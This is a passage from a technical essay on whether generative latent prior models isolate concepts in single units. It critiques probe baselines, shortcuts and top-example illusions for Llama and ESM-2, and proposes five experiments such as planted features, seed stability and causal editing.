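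Random baselines can also raise doubts about the description test. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to SAEs trained on language models with random weights. The scores did not reliably separate these models from trained ones, probably because even a random network gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can still find features for individual words.

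This suggests another control for GLPs, training one on the activations of an untrained host. An untrained GLP would show how much of the score comes from having many units, while a GLP trained on an untrained host would show how much comes from patterns already present in the text. Those patterns could account for much of the score on tasks about two-word phrases such as "living room".

### Control tasks

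John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a different kind of baseline in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They were concerned that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself, so that its score would be a poor measure of what the representation encodes. To test for this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and also trained the probe to predict these labels. A probe can succeed on this control task only by memorising which word has which label. If it does nearly as well on the control task as on the real one, its real score is weak evidence that the representation encodes the concept.

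A probe with one input has almost no capacity to memorise, but searching for the unit adds some, because picking one of 196,608 units amounts to nearly 18 yes-or-no choices, compared with 11 for a pool of 2,048. Testing whether this matters requires labels that are arbitrary but consistent, so that what the search finds on the training data still applies to the test data. Shuffling the labels of individual examples wouldn't work, since every unit would then score 0.5 on the test data.

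Neither GLP study includes control tasks, though ESM-2 is well suited to them. There are 524,287 ways to divide the 20 amino acids into two groups, and most have no biological meaning. A researcher could pick 110 of these divisions at random and find the best unit for each. If meta-neurons beat the other units by as much on these arbitrary groups as on the Swiss-Prot annotations, their lead would reflect the variety of units available rather than a closer match to biological concepts. For Llama, the task could be to predict a random label assigned to the last word of the text.

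### The choice of noise level

GLPs have a noise level, a setting that the host's neurons lack. Luo and colleagues describe it as a hyperparameter they selected, but they don't say which data they used to select it. If they used the test scores, the reported average would be slightly too high.

The effect should be small, however. Suppose they tried three equally good noise levels and kept the one with the best average test score. The standard error of each average is about 0.013, so if the three errors were unrelated, the best average would be only about 0.01 too high. The actual bias should be smaller, because most of the error comes from which tasks are in the collection, and all the noise levels share those tasks. Hinjos and Urcelay avoid the problem by choosing the noise level together with the unit, using only the training proteins.

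### The rise with training

Luo and colleagues' scaling experiments allowed only one candidate per block, so the deepest GLP had 24 candidates and the shallowest had 3. Suppose the candidates' scores on a task were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of 24 would then beat the best of 3 by about 0.03 on average, even if the deeper GLP's units were no better than the shallower one's.

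This can't explain why scores also rise during a single training run, since the number of blocks stays the same. But part of that rise could come from choosing the best units in the finished GLP and then scoring those same units at earlier stages of training, as Luo and colleagues seem to have done. It's unclear from the preprint whether they did this or searched for the best units again at each stage.

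An example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the average unit scores 0.55 on a task throughout training and the best one scores 0.80 at the end. If units' scores at an earlier stage have a correlation of 0.6 with their final scores, and are equally spread out, the chosen unit's expected score at that stage is

0.55 + 0.6 × (0.80 − 0.55) = 0.70.

If another unit scored 0.80 at that earlier stage, a plot would show a rise from 0.70 to 0.80 even though the best available unit scored 0.80 at both stages. Repeating the search for the best unit at every checkpoint would remove this effect.

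The dense scores, which involve no single unit to trace back, also rise with computation. But they could rise just because a better-trained GLP preserves more of the activation, so they don't show that concepts are moving into single units.

A better fit to the activations also doesn't guarantee cleaner units. Korznikov and colleagues built each artificial activation by adding together a few of 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs they tested explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three recovered only 3. The fourth design, which allows exactly the same number of active features for every input, recovered 99.9% of them. The test used SAEs, not density models, but it shows that a network can fit the data fairly well without its units matching the features that produced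 the data.

### Shortcuts in the tasks

Some of the meta-neurons' high scores surely come from clues such as text length or punctuation, as they do for the SAE features that Kantamneni and colleagues examined. But to explain the whole lead over MLP neurons, these clues would have to raise meta-neurons' scores more than MLP neurons' scores, and on many tasks. The lead averages 0.05 over 113 tasks, so if meta-neurons gained 0.1 more than MLP neurons wherever a clue was available, this would have to happen on about half the tasks. That is possible, but it would be a strange coincidence unless GLPs are generally better at isolating such clues, in which case they probably isolate simple properties of text well.

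The protein tasks have a shortcut that is easier to measure. Some annotations apply almost entirely to one amino acid. Every positive example of N-linked glycosylation is an asparagine, but only about 4% of the residues in a typical protein are. A unit that detected asparagine perfectly and responded to nothing else would give about 4% of the negatives the same score as the positives and rank the rest below them, for an AUC of 0.98.

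The best meta-neurons for this annotation score 0.989 on the smaller host and 0.993 on the larger one, only slightly more than an asparagine detector would. If they work by detecting asparagine, we estimate that their AUC for distinguishing asparagines with a sugar from those without would be about 0.73 on the smaller host and 0.83 on the larger one. They would then carry some information about glycosylation, but much less than their overall scores suggest.

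The best MLP neuron in the larger host scores 0.701 on glycosylation, far below a plain asparagine detector. The gap of 0.29 could therefore arise because one meta-neuron singles out asparagine and no MLP neuron in that layer does, even if the GLP hasn't isolated a subtle biochemical concept. The same shortcut could also work for other annotations of chemical changes that affect only one or two kinds of amino acid. It can't explain the meta-neurons' lead on domains and motifs, which make up most of the 110 annotations and contain many different amino acids.

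### Misleading top examples

Passages that strongly activate a unit can mislead readers who use them to confirm a high score. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most activated individual units of BERT, an early Google language model. A unit's top sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but its top sentences from another dataset could share a completely different one.

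Luo and colleagues searched a single source, about 16,000 web documents, and used only the first 64 tokens of each. Their examples therefore come only from the openings of documents, where headlines and introductions are common. A unit might also respond to something that usually appears later in a document, and this search would miss it.

A short list of top examples also favours the most common trigger. Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to baseball and chess, and baseball appears in ten times as many documents. The probability that the top three examples are all about baseball is then (10/11)³, or about 75%.

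The project page that Luo and colleagues published alongside the preprint shows a third meta-neuron, besides the ones for baseball and contradiction. It is the best unit for entailment, the task of labelling whether one sentence follows from another. Its top passages are the beginning of a page about a diet called the bean protocol, a list of questions and answers about stabilising soil, and a directory entry for a Ninja Turtles fan site. None is an obvious case of entailment, but all three name something and then say what it is. The first two open with a "What is" question, and the directory entry has a description field. Judging by these passages, "introduces and defines something" would be a better name for the unit than "entailment".

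## What evidence would show that the separation is real?

A GLP would score well on single-unit probes if it gave each concept its own unit. It could also score well if a large pool of mixed units happened to include a good detector for each concept, or if the detectors relied on shortcuts. Five experiments would help distinguish these explanations. Neither GLP study reports any of them, although researchers have run similar ones on SAEs. Most of the five need an untrained GLP as a baseline, for the reasons given in the previous section.

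### Planting known features

No one has a complete list of Llama's features to check a unit against, but researchers can choose the features themselves when they use artificial activations. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates such activations for testing SAEs. It randomly selects which features are present, gives each one a strength, and adds up their directions. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be present only when a general one such as "dog" is too. The program makes hundreds of thousands of activations a second, so it could produce a billion, as many as Luo and colleagues used, within a few hours.

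A researcher would train a GLP on these activations and compare every meta-neuron with all 16,384 features. SynthSAEBench matches SAE features to planted ones partly by their decoder directions, which meta-neurons don't have. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which uses the same artificial data to check common SAE scores, includes a more suitable measure. It matches each unit to the planted feature that correlates best with the unit's activity. Because meta-neurons are almost never exactly zero, the researcher would also have to choose a threshold above which each one counts as active.

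AUC would be a poor score for this experiment. Suppose a feature is present in one activation in 1,000, and a unit fires on all of those and on 1% of the others. Its AUC is 0.995, yet the feature is absent about ten out of every eleven times the unit fires. The F1 score, which penalises false alarms, is 0.17. Ordinary dense probes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained with labels averaged an AUC of 0.9999 and an F1 of 0.97. The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88.

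If learning the distribution separates features, the units of a trained GLP should match individual features much better than those of an untrained GLP of the same size. This should hold even as the researcher makes the features overlap more by reducing the number of dimensions. If the high scores come mainly from the number of units, adding units should raise the best AUC for each feature but leave the typical unit as mixed as before. With Luo and colleagues' proportions, a GLP for these activations would have 3,072 meta-neurons in each block, so it would have fewer units than features with five blocks and more with six.

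Researchers would also need to check whether GLP units blend correlated features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that SAEs do this when they can use too few features at a time, even if the true directions are perpendicular. A GLP's baseball unit might also respond to correlated features, because they help the GLP remove noise. To test this, a researcher could train a GLP on activations in which certain features are correlated, then test it on activations in which the same features occur independently. A clean unit would respond only to its own feature.

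The directions in SynthSAEBench are close to random, whereas a real network arranges its features during training. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses a more realistic setup in this respect. It records which common words appear in each piece of a real text, then trains an autoencoder to compress these records. The words are the known features, and their correlations come from real writing.

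A failure on artificial data would be more informative than a success. SynthSAEBench builds its activations from sparse features, which is the easiest case for the hypothesis, so a GLP that failed there would probably do no better on Llama. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real language model has or how much they overlap, so a GLP could pass this test and still mix Llama's features.

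### Starting from the units

Single-unit probes pick out at most 113 of the 98,304 meta-neurons for Llama 8B. To learn about the rest, a researcher could choose 200 meta-neurons at random and run several million tokens of text through the host and the GLP. For each unit, the researcher would collect passages that produce values across its whole range, including negative ones. Judges who don't know the type of unit would then count how many unrelated things trigger it. The researcher would do the same for MLP neurons, SAE features and the units of an untrained GLP.

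A sample of 200 units is enough to estimate the share of clean ones to within about 7 percentage points. The number of passages checked per unit matters too. If a second trigger causes 1% of a unit's strong responses, a random sample of three passages that produce strong responses will miss it 97% of the time, while a sample of 300 will miss it 5% of the time.

If the separation is real, most of the sampled meta-neurons should have a single trigger, and more of them should do so than in the other groups. If it is an artefact, the winning units may appear to have a single trigger while most of the other meta-neurons respond to several unrelated things. Some meta-neurons may not represent concepts, because a GLP also has to estimate the noise. Rereading the same activations with fresh noise would identify these units, since their values would change a lot.

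Counting triggers by hand is slow. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic method for vision models. It takes the inputs that activate a unit most, calculates how much every unit in the previous layer contributed to each activation, and groups inputs with similar contributions. The number of groups is an estimate of the number of concepts. The method needs no labels, but it covers only the strongest activations. It could also count one concept twice if the network detects it in two ways, for instance in English and in French. It would need some adaptation for meta-neurons, because a meta-neuron multiplies two weighted sums.

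Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, propose a different score that also needs no labels. They call a unit active on an input if its value is above its average on the training data. They then take pairs of inputs that activate the unit and calculate

(number of units active on both inputs) / (number of units active on at least one).

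The unit's score is the average over up to 1,000 random pairs. A unit for bird wings should usually be active together with units for beaks and feathers, so the inputs that activate it should have many active units in common. A unit that responds to both islands and musical instruments should get a lower score, because pictures of islands and pictures of instruments have less in common.

In tests on SAEs for image models, the score mostly agreed with an existing measure based on how similar the images were. With the vision model DINOv3, the correlation was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings. But the score measures whether a unit's triggers occur in similar contexts, which is only a rough guide to selectivity. A unit that detects capital letters could score badly because capitals appear in all kinds of text, while a unit that responds to both baseball and stadium food could score well.

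The score can also miss a minor trigger. Suppose the average overlap is 0.30 between two baseball texts or two chess texts, and 0.02 between a baseball text and a chess text. A unit that responds equally often to both subjects scores 0.16, but one with 90% of its responses to baseball and 10% to chess scores 0.25. A clean unit for a slightly broader subject could also score 0.25.

An SAE has few active features per input, so two unrelated inputs share almost none. If half of a GLP's meta-neurons are above their averages on any given input, two unrelated inputs would have an overlap of about one third by chance. SAE and GLP scores would therefore not be comparable without a stricter threshold for counting meta-neurons as active.

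Copies of a unit would also inflate its score. Suppose two inputs activate 20 different units between them and share 2, for an overlap of 0.10. If one of the shared units had nine copies in other blocks, the inputs would share 11 of 29, and the overlap would rise to 0.38. A researcher could avoid both problems by using the same outside set of features to describe the inputs for every kind of unit, but the result would then depend on that set.

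### Separating the training from the architecture

Luo and colleagues' comparison of GLPs with SAEs changes both the depth of the network and the task it learns. To separate these differences, a researcher could train three networks with the same number of blocks and units:

- a GLP that removes noise from real activations
- a network that reconstructs real activations without any added noise
- a network that removes noise from Gaussian data with the same means and covariances as real activations

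All three would then take the same single-unit tests on real activations.

The reconstruction network needs some restriction, because a GLP's blocks are wider than the activation and could copy it unchanged. The researcher could force the network to compress the activation to a few hundred numbers halfway through, but would have to do the same in the other two networks to keep the comparison fair.

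The Gaussian network would show how much comes from the architecture and covariances alone, since removing noise from Gaussian data doesn't require detecting concepts.

| Networks that score as well as the GLP | Likely source of the GLP's advantage |
|---|---|
| Neither | Learning to remove noise from real activations |
| Only the reconstruction network | Structure in real activations, learned with or without noise |
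| Only the Gaussian network | Learning to remove noise, even from data without concepts |
| Both | The architecture and the number of units |

The results would probably be less clear-cut than this, so the researcher should train each network several times and compare the scores on each task. Repeating the training is manageable, since Luo and colleagues report that their longest run took 5.6 days on a single GPU.

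A GLP may learn to detect rare concepts mostly at intermediate noise levels. To test this, a researcher could train several GLPs on all noise levels, giving a different range of levels extra weight in each one's loss. If the idea is right, the GLP with extra weight on the middle levels should have the cleanest units.

The evidence on more powerful encoders is mixed. O'Neill and colleagues found that SAE features from a deeper encoder were easier to describe. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, however, tested a design called matching pursuit, which finds the dictionary entry that best fits an activation, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats on what remains. This resembles explaining away. Matching pursuit reconstructed the artificial activations better than any other design they tested, but its features matched the planted ones poorly. When they packed the planted features into fewer dimensions,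 the reconstructions got better while the match got worse.

They conclude that a flexible encoder can use accidental overlaps between features to improve its reconstructions without learning the features themselves. A deep GLP might find similar ways to lower its loss. Training on noisy inputs might discourage this, but only a direct comparison would show whether it does.

### Training again from a different seed

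If training favours one unit per concept, GLPs trained from different random weights should end up with similar units. But their units could differ if many mixtures fit the data equally well.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, provide a standard of comparison. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, but with different random seeds. They paired up the features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one matching between two sets. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this criterion, the SAEs shared 42% of their features on the small language model Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries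 reduced it.

Features without a partner in the other SAE could still be easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activations well. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. So an interpretable unit will not necessarily reappear when training is repeated.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. This is more stability than Paulo and Belrose found, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the models and dictionary sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones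 tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, and removing them worsened the reconstructions only slightly.

Although the individual unstable features changed from run to run, together they covered much the same lower-dimensional part of activation space. This suggests that the SAEs found the same structure but divided it into features differently. If GLPs did the same with concepts such as baseball and chess, a probe might find a good baseball unit in every run even though each run's unit mixed the concepts differently.

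Meta-neurons are harder to match than SAE features, because each GLP has its own internal coordinates and the weights of later blocks can't be compared directly. A researcher could instead give two GLPs the same activations with the same noise and compare the values of their units. But correlation can miss pairs of units that detect the same rare concept. Suppose two units both rise by 5 when baseball is present, which happens 1% of the time, and otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Both detect baseball well, but their correlation is only 0.20. The researcher should therefore also check whether the same inputs produce the highest values in both units.

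Regression could show whether the two GLPs had divided the same structure differently. If a unit in the first GLP matches no single unit in the second, but does match a weighted sum of ten, then the second GLP has the same information spread across several units. The sum has to use few units, because a large enough set could reproduce almost anything in the activation.

If the separation is real, units that detect concepts should have close matches in most runs, and the matched units should respond to the same secondary triggers, if any. Units that detect concepts should also match more often than SAE features do under the same rule, and more often than the units of two untrained GLPs. A low match rate would suggest the units depend on chance. But a high rate wouldn't prove the units are clean, because training could repeatedly produce the same mixture or the same detector of text length.

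### Changing one unit

In the tests so far, researchers have only observed units. In a causal test, a researcher would add noise to an activation from the host, hold one meta-neuron at a chosen value while the GLP removes the noise, and put the result back into the host to see what changes. Hinjos and Urcelay suggest this kind of editing as future work. A meta-neuron's usual value depends on the noise level, so the researcher should adjust the chosen value at each denoising step to match the unit's usual value when the concept is present.

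If the separation is real, raising the baseball unit should make the host more likely to write about baseball, and lowering it should make the host less likely to. Neither change should affect other subjects or fluency much. If the unit is a mixture, changing it may also affect chess or some unrelated subject. A researcher could check for such side effects by putting probes for the other 112 tasks in a later layer of the host.

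The test needs a control run without any edit, because removing noise alone can change the output. It should also compare the edit with equally large changes to random meta-neurons and with ordinary steering using a fixed vector. If the fixed vector worked just as well, the meta-neuron would have no practical advantage for steering.

It would be best to measure the host's predictions immediately, before it generates much text. Hinjos and Urcelay found that the benefit of cleaning up steered activations disappeared once ESM-2 had turned them into amino acids and computed new activations from the finished protein. Repeatedly rewriting the protein also did damage without any steering or GLP correction, lowering a structure predictor's average confidence from 0.37–0.65 to 0.23–0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

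The same study shows that a feature can detect a concept well without giving control over it. Hinjos and Urcelay chose the SAE feature that best detected zinc fingers, with an F1 of 0.907. They started from random sequences of 25 to 40 amino acids, held the feature at a fixed value in every position, and had ESM-2 fill in the sequence. They tried values from 1, about the highest the feature reaches on real proteins, up to 8, with and without a GLP correction. They made 100 sequences for each combination, 1,600 in all, and none contained a complete zinc finger.

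The edit did make more of the sequences partly resemble a zinc finger. At a value of 3 with the GLP correction, 99% did, compared with 67% when the feature was left alone. With the correction, the sequences also contained more of the amino acid histidine. But to hold a zinc ion, a zinc finger needs two histidines and two cysteines in the right places. Applying the same edit at every position can change how common each amino acid is, but it can't put them in those places.

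The method worked better on helices, which depend mainly on nearby amino acids. Holding the helix feature at 1 raised the share of residues in helices from 54% to 73% without the GLP correction. The failure with zinc fingers may therefore be due more to the editing method than to the feature. The same problem could arise in language. Pushing towards baseball at every token might be enough to change the subject, but pushing towards contradiction could add the word "but" without producing two sentences that contradict each other.

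A detector can also fail as a control because it reads information that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose an activation has two coordinates,

x₁ = c + n and x₂ = n,

where c is the strength of a concept and n is something unrelated, such as text length. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals c, so a unit with weights 1 and −1 detects the concept perfectly. But if we push the activation along those weights, adding 1 to x₁ and subtracting 1 from x₂, c rises by 2 and n falls by 1. To change only the concept, we would have to leave x₂ alone. The unit needs x₂ to cancel the unrelated part, even though the concept has no effect on x₂.

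SAEs and GLPs have separate weights for reading and writing, so they can avoid this problem, but a detection score doesn't test the writing weights. A meta-neuron also acts alongside thousands of others, so if we raise only the baseball unit, the others may still represent a different topic strongly enough that later blocks undo the change. A failed edit therefore wouldn't prove that a unit is mixed. If an edit succeeded with few side effects, that would be strong evidence that the unit stands for the concept within the GLP and that the host responds to the result in the same way. It wouldn't show that the host has a matching unit.

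### The five tests compared

| Test | Expected if separation is real | Expected from an artefact | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted features | Most units match one known feature, even as overlap grows | More units raise the best scores, but typical units stay mixed | On SAEs, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso; not in either GLP study |
| Randomly chosen units | Most units have one trigger across their whole range | Probe winners look clean, but most other units are mixed | Similar tests on SAEs; Luo and colleagues looked only at top examples for probe winners |
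| Training against architecture | The GLP beats equally large networks trained on reconstruction or Gaussian data | All three networks score about the same | Noise experiments on smaller networks; not in either GLP study |
| Different random seeds | The same concept units return in most runs | Each run has different mixtures, perhaps covering the same subspace | On SAEs, by Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues; not in either GLP study |
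| Changing one unit | The intended concept changes, with few side effects | Unrelated concepts change too, or random edits work as well | Hinjos and Urcelay edited SAE features but left meta-neurons to future work |
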